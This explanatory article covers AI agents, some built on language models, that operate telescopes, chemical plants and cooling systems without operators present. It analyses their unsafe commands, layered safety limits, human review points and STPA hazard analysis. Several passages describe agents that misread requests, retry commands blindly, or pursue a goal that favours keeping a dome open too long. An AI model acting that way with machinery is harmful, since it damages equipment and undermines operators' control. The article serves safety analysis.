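# AI agents that run physical facilities without an operator present: unintended control, attribution and safe actuation

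## What it means for an AI agent to run a physical facility

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools that other programs provide. Most agents today use a large language model to do this. When an organisation connects an agent to the control system of a laboratory, building or industrial plant, some of its actions move machinery, and this can happen while nobody is on site. Astronomical observatories are useful to study because they have run unattended since the 1980s, long before language models, and their builders recorded much of what went wrong.

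### One night without an observer

STELLA is a pair of 1.2-metre telescopes at Izaña on Tenerife that began regular work without an observer in May 2006. At dusk a program checks the weather and opens the roof, whose two halves run on crane motors. A motorised mount swings the telescope to its first target, a camera takes the exposure, and the mount turns to the next target while the camera reads out. In *Three years of experience with the STELLA robotic observatory*, Granzer, Weber and Strassmeier (2010) describe the work as replacing a regular observer's troubleshooting skills with software.

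Almost every device in that sequence can do harm. A roof that stays open lets in rain and, on Tenerife, dust. A roof that closes at the wrong moment can be worse. Genet recalls in *History of Robotic and Remotely Operated Telescopes* that the roof at an early robotic site in Arizona was so low that it could "decapitate" any telescope that had failed to park. STELLA's designers avoided this by making the roof able to close with the telescopes in any position. If a mount points a telescope at the Sun, the optics focus sunlight onto whatever sits behind the mirror. A cooled camera can be damaged if its cooling stops abruptly. Weather sensors move nothing, but a false "dry" reading leaves everything else exposed. Remote power switches are usually used to restart a frozen computer, but switching off the wrong outlet can cut power to the roof motor as rain arrives.

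The roof shows how such a facility works. A sensor turns a physical condition, here humidity, into a signal. An actuator turns a signal into a physical effect. The crane motors are actuators, as are valves, heaters and relays. A controller, the computer nearest the machinery, reads the sensors and drives the actuators by fixed logic. The cycle from reading to movement to the next reading is a control loop.

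STELLA's loop closes the roof when humidity rises above 70% and may reopen it once humidity has stayed below 60% for two hours. It also closes the roof when wind reaches 20 metres per second, and the roof can reopen only after the wind has fallen below 10 and twenty minutes have passed. After rain, the wait is four hours. The program ignores bad readings that last less than about two seconds, which filters out sensor glitches. Because closing takes 100 seconds, the program also extrapolates the humidity that far ahead in seven different ways and closes the roof early if at least six of them give more than 80%.

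The gap between the closing and reopening values matters because, with a single threshold and no wait, a reading that hovers around the limit would make the roof open and close all night. Genet describes a phone call from a colleague who had driven past the Arizona site and seen the roof open, close and open again. He doesn't give the cause, but a loop without enough delay would behave this way.

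Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Larger sites add a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, software that lets people monitor and command many controllers from one place. The individual controllers can still follow their own rules. At STELLA, the building control works independently of every other system, and a simple watchdog, a separate process that acts when a signal stops, closes the roof if the computers crash.

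An agent is added as the top layer of this arrangement. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides a scientific agent built on a language model into four parts: a planner that splits a request into steps, a memory, a set of available actions, and a verifier that checks results and can send the planner back to try again. The actions may include operating laboratory instruments. A common way to connect the instruments is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for letting language models call outside tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the values it needs. To close a roof, for example, the model writes a call to the "close roof" tool, and a program passes the call to the tool, which closes the roof. The result returns to the model as text.

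### Automated, robotic and autonomous

None of this history required a language model, and "autonomous" in astronomy does not imply one. Pedersen, Degen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of installation in *Astra*, a paper describing their own observatory control software. Automated systems run rigid, predefined sequences. Robotic systems change their actions in response to sensors or incoming data. Autonomous observatories schedule themselves over many nights, assess safety continuously and recover from errors without human help.

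Usage is looser than that. Las Cumbres Observatory's *Robotic Telescopes* applies "robotic" to any telescope that observes without hands-on control, even one that gets its plan from an astronomer each evening. *Robotic Astronomy and the BOOTES Network of Robotic Telescopes* (Castro-Tirado, 2011) records the definitions that some 80 participants settled on at a 2009 workshop in Málaga. Those definitions put remotely operated telescopes, where a person elsewhere makes the requests, in a separate category, and they require that an autonomous system not endanger humans. The three-way split by Pedersen and colleagues is more useful here because it classifies systems by what they handle when something changes.

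The first modern robotic telescope was probably an 8-inch instrument at the University of Wisconsin. Around 1965, Arthur Code and his associates put it under the control of a minicomputer with 4,096 words of memory. The telescope measured how much starlight the atmosphere absorbed and shut down at dawn or in poor weather. Code (1992), in *The Wisconsin APT*, wrote that it ran from night to night without human input, and Genet puts the unattended run at three or four nights, but Pedersen and colleagues say people started each night's work. Code's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand.

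Automatic control of the building turned an automated telescope into an unattended site. From October 1983, Genet and Louis Boyd, who together ran the Fairborn Observatory, had telescopes that could find, centre and measure stars by themselves. But Genet's telescope was in Ohio, where the weather could turn during the night, and a person still had to respond when it did. He took to sleeping on a cot beside the telescope so that he could wake up and close the roof.

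In 1985 they began moving to Mount Hopkins in Arizona. A separate microcomputer there read the weather sensors, checked the limit switches on the roof and telescopes, moved the roof, and either authorised the telescopes to observe or commanded them to park. A bank of batteries could close the five-ton roof during mains failures, which were not unusual. After many weeks of supervised running, they drove away one morning and left the system on. For months afterwards they phoned the staff of neighbouring telescopes and asked them to check on it.

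Later telescopes could react to a wider range of events. ROTSE-I, built to catch the flash of gamma-ray bursts, took alerts over the internet, dropped its current task and turned to the new position within seconds. The Liverpool Telescope and the Las Cumbres network then showed that telescopes could work robotically through a queue of requests for years and across continents. Until Pedersen and colleagues replaced the software at SPECULOOS, a group of four one-metre telescopes in Chile, someone still had to connect every night to check the system and launch the plan, and any fault outside the scripted recoveries stopped work until a person intervened. Larger facilities still tend to have human operators, even where much of the hardware runs automatically, according to *A telescope control and scheduling system for the Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer* (2020).

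### Advice, schedules and commands

"AI runs the telescope" can describe very different arrangements, and the risk depends on which one an observatory has.

In the mildest arrangement, the AI advises people. *UK and South Africa Team Up to Build AI-Powered "Intelligent Observatory"* (iAfrica.com) describes two such tools that the South African Astronomical Observatory and Britain's Hartree Centre are building. One is a monitoring system that warns staff of likely equipment faults. The other is a search tool that uses language models to find the right log or research paper during a busy night. A wrong answer can still mislead someone, but nothing moves until a person acts on it.

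AI can also choose the schedule, meaning what to observe and when. Observatories did this with ordinary formulas for decades. STELLA's approach starts from a merit score for each target,

m(t) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(t),

where each fᵢ measures one consideration at time t, such as the target's height in the sky, and wᵢ is the weight that astronomers have given it. The program picks the target with the highest score. Anyone who wants to know why a target won can read off the terms.

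In June 2026 a learned model did this job on the Víctor M. Blanco Telescope, a 4-metre instrument at Cerro Tololo in Chile. Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, started with records of 689 nights of the Dark Energy Survey, a six-year project that mapped about 5,000 square degrees of southern sky with the same telescope. An expert-designed program called obstac had chosen the targets on those nights. The team gave a neural network the state of the night at each step (where the telescope pointed, the Moon's position, the sky's brightness and the blurring by the air) and trained it to predict obstac's next choice. This method, called behaviour cloning, imitates recorded decisions without specifying what makes a decision good.

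The network could choose only from a list of 30,400 options, each pairing one of 6,080 patches of sky above the horizon with one of five colour filters. At each step, the network scored every option, software masked those with no unfinished field, and the remaining option with the highest score was chosen.

Hur and colleagues judged the results by effective exposure time, a measure of how much an exposure achieves compared with one in standard good conditions:

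t_eff = η² × (0.9″ / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b).

Here η is the atmosphere's transmission, FWHM the width of a star's blurred image, and b the sky brightness, which is compared with a dark reference value b_dark. When the team replayed held-out nights in simulation, with each of the model's choices affecting the ones that followed, t_eff was 6.9% (±3.4 points) below obstac's. The gap was close to zero at the start of the night and reached about 13% by the end. The likely reason is a small bias that compounds. The model favored short movements, so it tended to stay with a region of sky as that region sank towards the horizon, where the telescope looks through more air.

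The model scheduled 149 exposures on the real telescope over 5.2 hours in the second half of the night of 24 June, with a mean t_eff of 0.75. An offline replay of the same night gave the same figure. The match is a good sign for the simulator, but it comes from a single half-night with unusually good weather for the season.

Blanco's existing control systems turned the model's choices into movement, and two of the researchers and a scientist from the observatory's parent organisation carried out the deployment. The model had no output for opening or closing the dome, and Hur and colleagues do not say who or what managed the dome and monitored the weather that night. University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026) presents the work more favourably than the technical paper does. It mentions 13 years of data and a comparison with what astronomers did, and quotes Drlica-Wagner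 calling the model's performance "comparable to a human's ability". The technical paper reports six years of data and compares the model with a rule-based program, not with a human observer.

A poor scheduler mostly wastes expensive observing time, but an AI that issues hardware commands itself, such as opening the roof, turning the mount or cutting power to the camera, could damage the equipment. A language model has controlled a solar telescope through such commands since 2026. Ren and colleagues also list StarWhisper, an agent system that plans observations and structures instrument commands for telescopes, and Coscientist, which runs chemistry experiments.

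### What changes when an agent replaces fixed logic

STELLA's roof controller can take only two actions, opening and closing, while the Blanco model could take 30,400. An agent that commands hardware through a language model writes each command afresh, choosing the tool, the values and the order, so it can produce a combination that nobody has tried on that equipment. Designers can narrow the choice by predefining commands, as in Coscientist, which has four. But one of the four, "PYTHON", runs program code, which can do too many things to list briefly.

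Limits for an AI agent can also be written into its instructions. Ren and colleagues describe AutoLabs, a laboratory agent whose instructions include hardware specifications such as vial sizes and parameter limits. The model will usually follow these written limits, whereas a limit switch on a roof stops the motor regardless of any upstream program's output.

A humidity sensor can be wrong only about humidity. At Mount Hopkins, the morning reports once showed rain on two clear nights in a row because a bird had been defecating on the rain sensor. At worst, this fault could keep the roof shut under a clear sky. An agent also reads text, including requests from observers, error messages, old logs and manuals it has looked up. Anyone who can write to one of those sources has some influence, however slight, over how the agent moves the equipment.

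Nobody can therefore write out an agent's behaviour in advance the way Granzer and colleagues wrote out their roof rules. The contrast is not absolute, since fixed systems also surprise their builders, and Ren and colleagues argue that agents following a set template will produce structurally similar plans when given the same goal. But similar plans can still differ by one value in one command, and with machinery that difference can matter. The Blanco trial suggests that even a complete list of possible outputs is of limited help in predicting behaviour. All 30,400 of the model's possible choices were known, yet its simulated schedules diverged from obstac's early in every test night and never realigned.

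There is a case for accepting this. Fixed logic can't handle situations its script doesn't cover, as the SPECULOOS staff knew well. An agent that can read an unfamiliar error message and try something sensible might save a night of observations that a script would lose, but the same freedom lets it try something harmful.

An operator, the organisation that runs the facility and deploys the agent, therefore has three things to work out. The first is how the agent's control can spread beyond its task. An agent that needs a power switch to restart a camera may find that the roof motor is on the same unit. Its reach, meaning every device it can affect directly or through other devices, is then wider than its task. The second is what can limit that control when nobody is there to cut the power. The third is how to establish, after something has moved, whether the agent, a person or an ordinary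 program caused it, and who is responsible for the result.

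## How a language model's decision becomes a telescope movement

A language model controls a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the coast of eastern China. The telescope is a magnetograph, which maps the Sun's magnetic field from the polarisation of sunlight. It also photographs the chromosphere, the layer above the visible surface where flares brighten. The station is part of the Chinese Meridian Project, a national network for monitoring space weather. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the control software of the same name, which began running there in April 2026.

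For two and a half years before that, fixed rules had run the telescope, making a magnetic map every 15 minutes and a chromospheric image every three. The rules covered only two sky conditions, clear and cloudy, and included no way to detect a flare. Anyone who wanted an unusual observation had to know the instrument's internal commands. Tong and colleagues wanted a system that could handle several difficult conditions at once. This section follows one of their examples, in which a region of the Sun looks ready to flare while cloud drifts towards it. They present it as an illustration of the workflow, not as a record of a particular day.

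### Three reports and a decision

Three "perception agents" run in parallel. Each uses an ordinary image-analysis program to take measurements. Its language model then combines these with notes on past observations and writes advice with a confidence score.

The cloud agent uses photographs of the whole sky. Its program draws a circle around the Sun, thirty times the size of the solar disc, and divides it into a core and a ring of eight sectors aligned with the Sun's motion. The status is BLOCKED if cloud darkens more than 60% of the core, and PARTIAL if it darkens 30% to 60%. The status is APPROACHING, as in this example, if cloud darkens less than 20% of the core but more than 40% of the area ahead of the Sun. The status does not include an arrival time. Tong and colleagues plan to photograph the sky every ten seconds so that the agent can warn 15 to 30 minutes ahead.

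The flare agent looks for sunspots, checks them against the magnetic map, and adds bright chromospheric patches near the Sun's edge, where spots are hard to see. Here it reports an active region, an area of strong magnetic field, with a high probability of flaring. The data-quality agent checks, among other things, whether wind is shaking the telescope. The instrument takes two frames in succession, in different polarisations, and subtracts one from the other, so any shift between them produces a false signal around the Sun's edge. The program measures the scatter in a thin ring there and flags the map if the scatter exceeds a set value. Suppose the air is calm.

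The agents' advice also depends on whether the central model accepted their earlier advice. Each stored piece of experience has a weight w, which rises to w + 0.1(1 − w) when the central model accepts advice and falls to 0.85w when it rejects advice. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after one acceptance or 0.425 after one rejection. Every night, a language model also condenses the day's events into three to five "insights" for later use. The agents could therefore give different advice for the same sky in April and in July. A weakness of this scheme is that a mistake becomes more influential each time the central model accepts it.

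The central model is MiniMax M2.7, a large language model that runs inside AutoClaw, a commercial agent-hosting program from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model reads the three reports and settles conflicts between them. In the example, it decides to switch to rapid flare observation and pause automatically if the cloud arrives. This is sensible because it lets the telescope record the flare while the sky is clear.

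It is less clear whether the answer needed a language model. Tong and colleagues argue that fixed rules cover only the scenarios somebody has listed and can't reason about new combinations. But the example has only sixteen combinations, from four cloud statuses, a telescope that shakes or doesn't, and a flare that is likely or not. An engineer could write down a response to each in an afternoon. A model might still do better by using the confidence scores and past experience. Tong and colleagues compare JW-ASTClaw only with the old system, which had no flare detector or image-quality monitor, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the language model from that of better sensing.

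### From a sentence to seven subsystems

At this point the decision is still text. A program between the model and the telescope turns it into commands in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model fills in a structured record with the wavelength, observing mode, scan settings and timing that the decision requires. In the example, the record specifies an image every two seconds at 6563 ångströms, a red wavelength that hydrogen emits. It also specifies five exposure lengths, from a fifth of the normal exposure to the full exposure. The short exposures keep a bright flare from saturating the camera, and the long ones keep its surroundings visible.

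A fixed file then translates the record into low-level commands with the right order, format and pauses. The telescope has more than 50 such commands across seven subsystems, which handle observation control, the telescope itself, its instruments, communications, environmental sensing, power monitoring and central decisions. Tong and colleagues present the file mainly as a convenience for visiting scientists, but it may also be one of the better restrictions in the design. The model chooses what to observe and fills in the values, but it doesn't compose the low-level sequence, so it has much less freedom than an agent like Coscientist that can run code.

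In the third stage, software checks the sequence to confirm that the wavelength and exposure are within range and that every subsystem is in a state compatible with the command. The sequence then goes over the local network to the telescope, and the controllers carry it out. If the language model can't make sense of a request, the system returns an error message and nothing moves, but a request that the model confidently misreads still produces a complete record and continues to the next stage.

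Tong and colleagues measured less than 5 seconds from a plain-language command to its execution, which seems to exclude the time needed to decide on the command. A perception agent takes up to 2 seconds to analyse a frame, and they give no separate figure for how long the central model takes to choose a command. Rule-based scheduling takes less than 500 milliseconds. The rule-based system sends its command within 50 milliseconds, so nearly all of that time is spent communicating with the controllers over Modbus, an industrial protocol. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a flare that develops over minutes, but they would matter a great deal for a motor about to hit its end-stop, which is one reason to leave that kind of protection to the controllers.

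Tong and colleagues don't explain whether the automatic pause comes from fixed software that watches the cloud status and stops the exposures, or from the central model, which would receive every new status and make another decision. In the second arrangement, the pause would fail whenever the model did. The published thresholds also assign no status to a core that is between 20% and 30% dark with heavy cloud still ahead, a condition that would occur as a cloud moved from the ring into the core. The code must do something in that case, and the worst result for cloud is probably a few ruined images, but the same gap in a rule about rain would be more serious.

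### When the model stops answering

The central model runs on remote computers, and field stations lose their connections. JW-ASTClaw therefore has four levels of operation:

- **Level 0:** the remote model makes the decisions, with full advice from the perception agents.
- **Level 1:** the network is down. The perception agents stop using language models and produce plain data summaries, each in less than 100 milliseconds. A smaller model on a local computer, Qwen3.6-27B, is meant to take over the decisions.
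- **Level 2:** the local model has failed too, and the old rule-based system runs the telescope.
- **Level 3:** a person observes manually.

A monitoring program keeps checking whether the remote model responds. After three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the program moves the system to Level 1, and the whole switch takes less than 60 seconds. One successful call moves the system back.

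With JW-ASTClaw, a connection that drops and recovers every minute or so could switch control back and forth between the remote model and its fallback. STELLA's designers would probably have required a longer wait before returning control to the remote model, as they did before reopening their roof. Tong and colleagues log the time of every switch, so the problem would be visible, but they report no test with an unreliable connection. They also don't explain what happens to an observation that the remote model started and was supposed to pause.

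Level 1 exists mostly as a design. The station did not yet have the hardware to run the local model properly, so Tong and colleagues had not compared its decisions with the remote model's. This gap matters because they intend the local model to run the finished system. The telescope normally sits on a physically isolated network, and they opened a controlled connection to the remote model only for the validation phase. Their results with MiniMax M2.7 therefore come from a model they plan to replace with one they haven't benchmarked. They also say that no observation commands leave the isolated network at any stage, which is hard to reconcile with a remote model making the observing decisions, unless they mean only the low-level commands.

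The fallback chain supports one of the paper's strongest claims, that the system can never become less capable than the automation it replaced, but only for outages. The system falls back only when the model gives no answer, so a prompt but bad answer keeps it at Level 0. If the model chooses a poor observation when the old rules would have chosen a good one, the telescope is less capable than it was under the old automation until that observation ends.

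### What the six safety layers can catch

For bad answers, Tong and colleagues rely on six layers of protection:

1. Instructions to the model restrict its subject matter and the structure of its output.
2. AutoClaw rejects any output that doesn't match the expected format.
3. The central decision system checks each command against physical constraints.
4. Each subsystem checks its own values, such as wavelength, exposure time and scan speed.
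5. Electronic circuits limit voltage, current and timing.
6. End-stops, mechanical interlocks and thermal fuses act on the hardware directly.

They conclude that this design "ensures safety independent of the AI system's correctness". The claim is reasonable for one class of error. If the model outputs a command for an exposure far beyond the permitted length, layers 3 and 4, which as described use no language model, would reject it regardless of the model's confidence. If both layers failed, the electronics and the end-stops would still prevent some kinds of damage. The first layer contributes least here, because it relies on the model to follow instructions and only makes bad output less likely.

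Other errors pass every check. Tong and colleagues give "change the scan range from ±0.5 to ±1.0 Å" as an example of a request that a scientist might type. Suppose the language model records ±0.1 instead. The output is on topic and correctly formatted. The telescope can presumably scan ±0.1 Å safely, so the central system and the subsystem both accept the value. The currents are normal and nothing comes near an end-stop. The telescope carries out the command but scans only a tenth of the range the scientist requested.

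All six layers can work as designed while this happens, because each compares the command with a limit, and none compares it with the request or with the sky. The arithmetic of layered protection makes the same point. If layer i misses a bad command with probability pᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the chance that the command gets through is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Six layers that each miss one bad command in ten would together let through one in a million if they failed independently. Real layers may fail together, which would let more through. A command that is wrong but within every limit passes every layer, and adding more layers of the same kind would not stop it. Requiring a fresh authorisation token for every command would not help either, because a misread command can carry a valid token.

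A narrow scan wastes an observation but harms nothing, and Tong and colleagues arguably promise only safety, not good science. Their limits ensure safety only if they cover every unsafe action, and which actions are unsafe depends on the site. Pointing at the Sun is routine at Ganyu but could ruin STELLA's camera. Tong and colleagues call their framework "generalizable" because another telescope could reuse the perception and decision parts, and only the execution part would need rewriting. But that part includes the command checks, so whoever installs the system elsewhere has to write new limits, and good performance at Ganyu is no evidence that those limits are right.

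The next site is likely to be the Huairou Solar Observing Station near Beijing, where the group is preparing a deployment. *Scientific-Intention Driven Embodied Intelligent Solar Telescope* (Lin, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the larger plan for its telescopes. A scientist would state a research question in ordinary language, and the system would propose hypotheses, plan the observations, carry them out and revise its strategy from the results. The dome, pointing system and cameras would become "skills" that a language model can call. The prototype behind this plan was a much smaller device that controls the temperature of an optical filter. A dome can damage a telescope in ways that a filter heater can't, so the dome's limits would have to cover those.

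### What Tong and colleagues tested

Most of the tests replayed archived observations through the software. The cloud program found every cloud event on ten dates across four seasons, with no false alarms. The active-region program counted 102 regions on ten other dates, against 100 in the official lists of the US agency NOAA. But missed regions and false detections cancel out in a total, and the daily counts agreed exactly on only four of the ten dates. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the two totals doesn't measure precision, that they tuned some thresholds on small sets of images, and that they haven't tested the agents in heavy snow or dust storms.

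Replay is a fair test of whether a program recognises cloud in a photograph, but it is much less informative about the step from advice to action. Tong and colleagues tried out the rapid observing mode but do not report how often the system recognises the start of a flare. They also do not score the central model's decisions when the agents disagree. The example of the flare and the cloud depends on both of these unmeasured abilities.

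The paper describes tests of the translation from plain language to commands in all seven subsystems and reports that every command ran correctly. It doesn't give the number of commands tried, which matters because a system that passes n representative tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be around 6% after fifty commands and 1% after three hundred.

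All of these commands were supposed to work. Testing the safety layers requires fault injection, which means sending commands that should not work, or disabling one layer to see whether the next one catches the problem. Tong and colleagues report no such tests. The case for the six layers is therefore based on their design. That is a decent case for commands that break a limit, since end-stops and fuses are old technology, but nobody outside the project can tell how often the software layers reject the commands they should.

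For each decision, the system records the perception agents' data and confidence scores, the full prompt and the model's raw response, the parsed command, the central decision system's verdict and its reason, and a confirmation or error from the execution. An investigator could use these records to locate the misread scan quickly, because the request would contain ±1.0 and the parsed command ±0.1. If the flare observation continued through thick cloud, the investigator could see whether the cloud agent had reported the wrong status or the central model had ignored the right one.

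The list has no separate entry for who made the request, though the wording of a prompt may reveal where it came from. Scientists and the central model send their commands through the same language interface, which Tong and colleagues consider an advantage because they have only one route to maintain.

### Where people check the plan instead

A person who read the scan command before it ran could have noticed the missing ångströms. Tong and colleagues don't describe such a check, and a flare would leave little time for one. Other astronomy projects keep the language model further from the moment of action, so people have time to check its work.

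*AI Agents for Ground-Based Gamma Astronomy* (Kostunin, Sotnikov et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote software for the configuration database of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Observatory, a gamma-ray facility. The model produced formal data structures from a written description of a telescope, and people examined the few places where these differed from a human-written version. The experiment did not involve moving a telescope.

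*StarWhisper Telescope* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works closer to the hardware, for a supernova survey that uses ten amateur telescopes at four sites in China. Its central agent, built on the language model Qwen-2.5, can call tools that plan a night, load the plan into a telescope's control software, and start or stop the observations. An ordinary program works out which galaxies are visible from each site and fills the time slots. This takes less than a minute per telescope, compared with an hour or more for a doctoral student. The division of labour is a good one, because when the team asked a Qwen model for targets without these tools, it tended to suggest famous galaxies, and its suggestions had little to do with when the galaxies were visible.

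People check the system at different points in different versions. In the first version, *StarWhisper Telescope* (2024), people verified the observation lists before the agent uploaded them, and they started observations with a request in ordinary language. If the software found a possible supernova, the agent wrote a proposal for follow-up observations, posted it in the observatory's group chat and added the target to the next day's lists. People could object at that stage, but the paper describes no required approval.

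In the journal version of *StarWhisper Telescope*, an astronomer reviews the list before it goes to the telescope, and the agent then sends the start command by itself when twilight ends. The system can also send a proposal for detailed follow-up on the observatory's 2.16-metre telescope, but people make the observation because that telescope isn't connected to the system. A revised preprint with the same title (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes an astronomer's review in its main text, but its supplement calls the final manual review "optional". The preprint claims that the system cuts human intervention by 90%, a figure that the journal version omits.

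An astronomer who reviews the list can catch mistakes that six layers of limits would miss, such as a galaxy that is observable but that nobody wanted to observe. The review happens before the night begins, so it covers the targets and their times but can't cover the weather during the night or a command that fails on the way to the telescope.

Wang and colleagues sent the agent 7,620 requests. It attempted 4,194 tool calls and completed about 70% of them. Planning always worked, but loading a plan into a telescope worked only about 30% of the time. They attribute these failures mainly to network delays that caused calls to time out. To avoid any risk of damage, they had disabled the programs that start and stop observations, so the test provides little evidence about how safely the agent handles those two commands.

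The agent's standing instructions, printed in Wang and colleagues' preprint, tell it to adjust its approach after a failure and "call the tool again until it is successful". A timeout doesn't show whether the first command arrived. Loading the same plan twice is probably harmless, but repeating a command such as "move ten degrees east" could move the telescope twenty degrees.

The system still depends on people to close its domes in bad weather. At Xinglong, the main site, observations are supposed to stop when humidity reaches 80% or the average wind speed reaches 10 metres per second. The agent can stop the exposures, but the domes are all manual. At Xinglong it warns the observers of another telescope under the same dome. Most of the other telescopes stand in small domes on villagers' rooftops, and when it rains there, the person who rents out the roof has to go up and close the dome.

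## Unsafe commands within the agent's own task

Motors on those village domes would let the agent close them when it rains, but also open them in the rain by mistake. This could happen without an attacker or access to the wrong equipment, because moving the domes would be part of the agent's job.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an engineering method for finding such mistakes in advance. STPA looks for the causes of accidents in how a system is controlled as well as in parts that break. Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards to avoid, maps which people and machines control which equipment, identifies the commands that could cause a hazard, and works out how each command might arise.

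### Four ways to get a dome wrong

An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that creates a hazard in a particular situation. Thomas (2013) lists four kinds, and all four can occur with a dome.

| | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent omits a needed command** | The dome stays shut on a clear night. This loses observing time but damages nothing. | Rain arrives and the dome stays open. |
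| **The agent gives a harmful command** | The dome opens in the rain. | A low roof closes onto a telescope that hasn't parked. |
| **The command comes too early, too late or out of order** | The dome opens ten minutes after rain, when STELLA's rule would wait four hours. | The agent waits for the first drops, although the roof takes 100 seconds to close. |
| **The action stops too soon or goes on too long** | The roof stops halfway and the telescope swings into it. | The roof stops short and leaves a gap, or the motor keeps pulling after the roof has shut. |

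The entries depend on the site. STELLA's roof can close with the telescopes in any position, so an unparked telescope is not a hazard there. A dome that stays shut on a clear night counts only if the operator listed lost observing time as a loss in the first step.

The last row also depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only send "close", and the controller runs the motor until a limit switch stops it, the agent can't leave the roof halfway. It can if it also has a "stop" command or can control the motor's power.

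The handbook divides each unsafe control action into five parts. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a short guide from a Japanese embedded-systems association, repeats the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brake. The brake unit (source) provides (type) a brake command (action) during a normal takeoff (context), which leads to the aircraft slowing down when it is too late to abort (listed hazard). For the dome, the agent provides the open command while the roof is still wet, and water drips onto the mirror.

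Whether a command is safe depends on the state of the equipment. "Close" is a valid command for an observatory roof whether or not the telescope has parked. But if rain starts while the telescope stands in the path of a low roof, closing the roof breaks the telescope and leaving it open soaks the telescope. The agent has to park the telescope first and accept some rain.

### Why a controller sends the wrong command

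Every controller relies on some picture of the equipment's current state, which STPA calls the process model. According to Thomas, accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. STELLA's consists of a handful of numbers, while a language model's comes largely from text. So if a tool returns "command accepted" when the roof motor starts, the language model may continue as if the roof had closed.

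Bad sensor readings are one cause of unsafe commands. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials in which a learned program controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings. Some sensors stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. When a reading was missing, the software could fill a short gap with an earlier one. This is reasonable for water temperature, which changes slowly, but an observatory that did the same with its rain sensor might keep a dome open because it was using a reading from before the rain.

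Accurate readings don't always correct an agent's mistaken view of the plant. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini, on a simulated chemical plant in which a drum was losing liquid. In several trials both models kept proposing to draw more liquid out of the drum, even though they had the relevant information about its contents and the control loops.

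A correct command can also arrive too late. An agent prevents damage only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, choose a command and carry it out, and t_harm is the time from the first sign of trouble to the damage. STELLA's humidity forecast covers its t_act of 100 seconds. An agent that needs another minute to decide would have to look a minute further.

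A command can serve the agent's goal and still be unsafe if the goal leaves out something important. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested was meant to use as little energy as possible. That goal didn't account for wear, so a separate rule prevented the chillers, which cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Similarly, an agent told to photograph as many galaxies as possible before dawn has a reason to keep the dome open a little longer than is wise.

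Equipment also changes while a controller's model of it stays the same. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once after cleaning. Sensors also drift, and correcting them can cause new problems. In some cases during the trials, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer, whose reading had an upper limit of 45°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, and the master thermometer read 45°F.

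Luo and colleagues rightly count this as an improvement that the program discovered. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit. Daily retraining would eventually fix this, though each day added only about 300 samples to a dataset that grew by roughly 10,000 a month.

Thomas (2025) adds conflicting commands to the list of causes. An agent might open a dome while the building's own computer tries to close it, each acting correctly on the readings it has.

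### Errors that nobody can roll back

Many software errors do little harm because someone can restore the previous version. *Grid-Agent* (2025), a system in which language models propose fixes for overloaded power networks, tries its changes in a sandbox and rolls them back automatically if they fail. This works well on the simulated networks used to test it. On a real network, closing a circuit breaker again restores the supply but doesn't undo the effects of the outage.

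A dome has the same asymmetry. If opening it lets water onto the mirror, the agent can close it again, but closing it won't remove the water. Whether the effects of a command can be undone therefore matters more than whether the command itself can be reversed.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, chose farming as a test for agents partly because nobody can take fertiliser or water back out of a field. The result also appears only at harvest, so an agent could repeat the same mistake for months before the damage became clear. Agents that run machinery often have neither the feedback within seconds nor the harmless retries that a programmer gets when code fails a test.

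### Language models in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* provides some of the most detailed measurements of these errors. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then separates the acetone in a distillation column. Ordinary control loops hold temperatures, levels and flows at their setpoints (target values). Eleven independent safety functions act when a measurement crosses a limit, and some shut the plant down.

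The agent works above both, much like a shift operator. It can change a setpoint, reduce the feed, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can send up to three commands at once and can't bypass the safety functions.

Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as tripped pumps, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then ran each scenario with four language models and five ways of checking the commands, 500 runs in all. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped.

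| Model | No check of consequences | Same model reviews the command | Simulation of the next 30 minutes | Fixed rules on evidence and procedure | Fixed rules plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every few minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

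Even without a check, three of the four models cut the stops from 18 to 7 when they made decisions only in response to new events. The checks made little consistent difference to those three, but they mattered for the weakest model and for the agent that intervened every few minutes. Each cell comes from a single run of each scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

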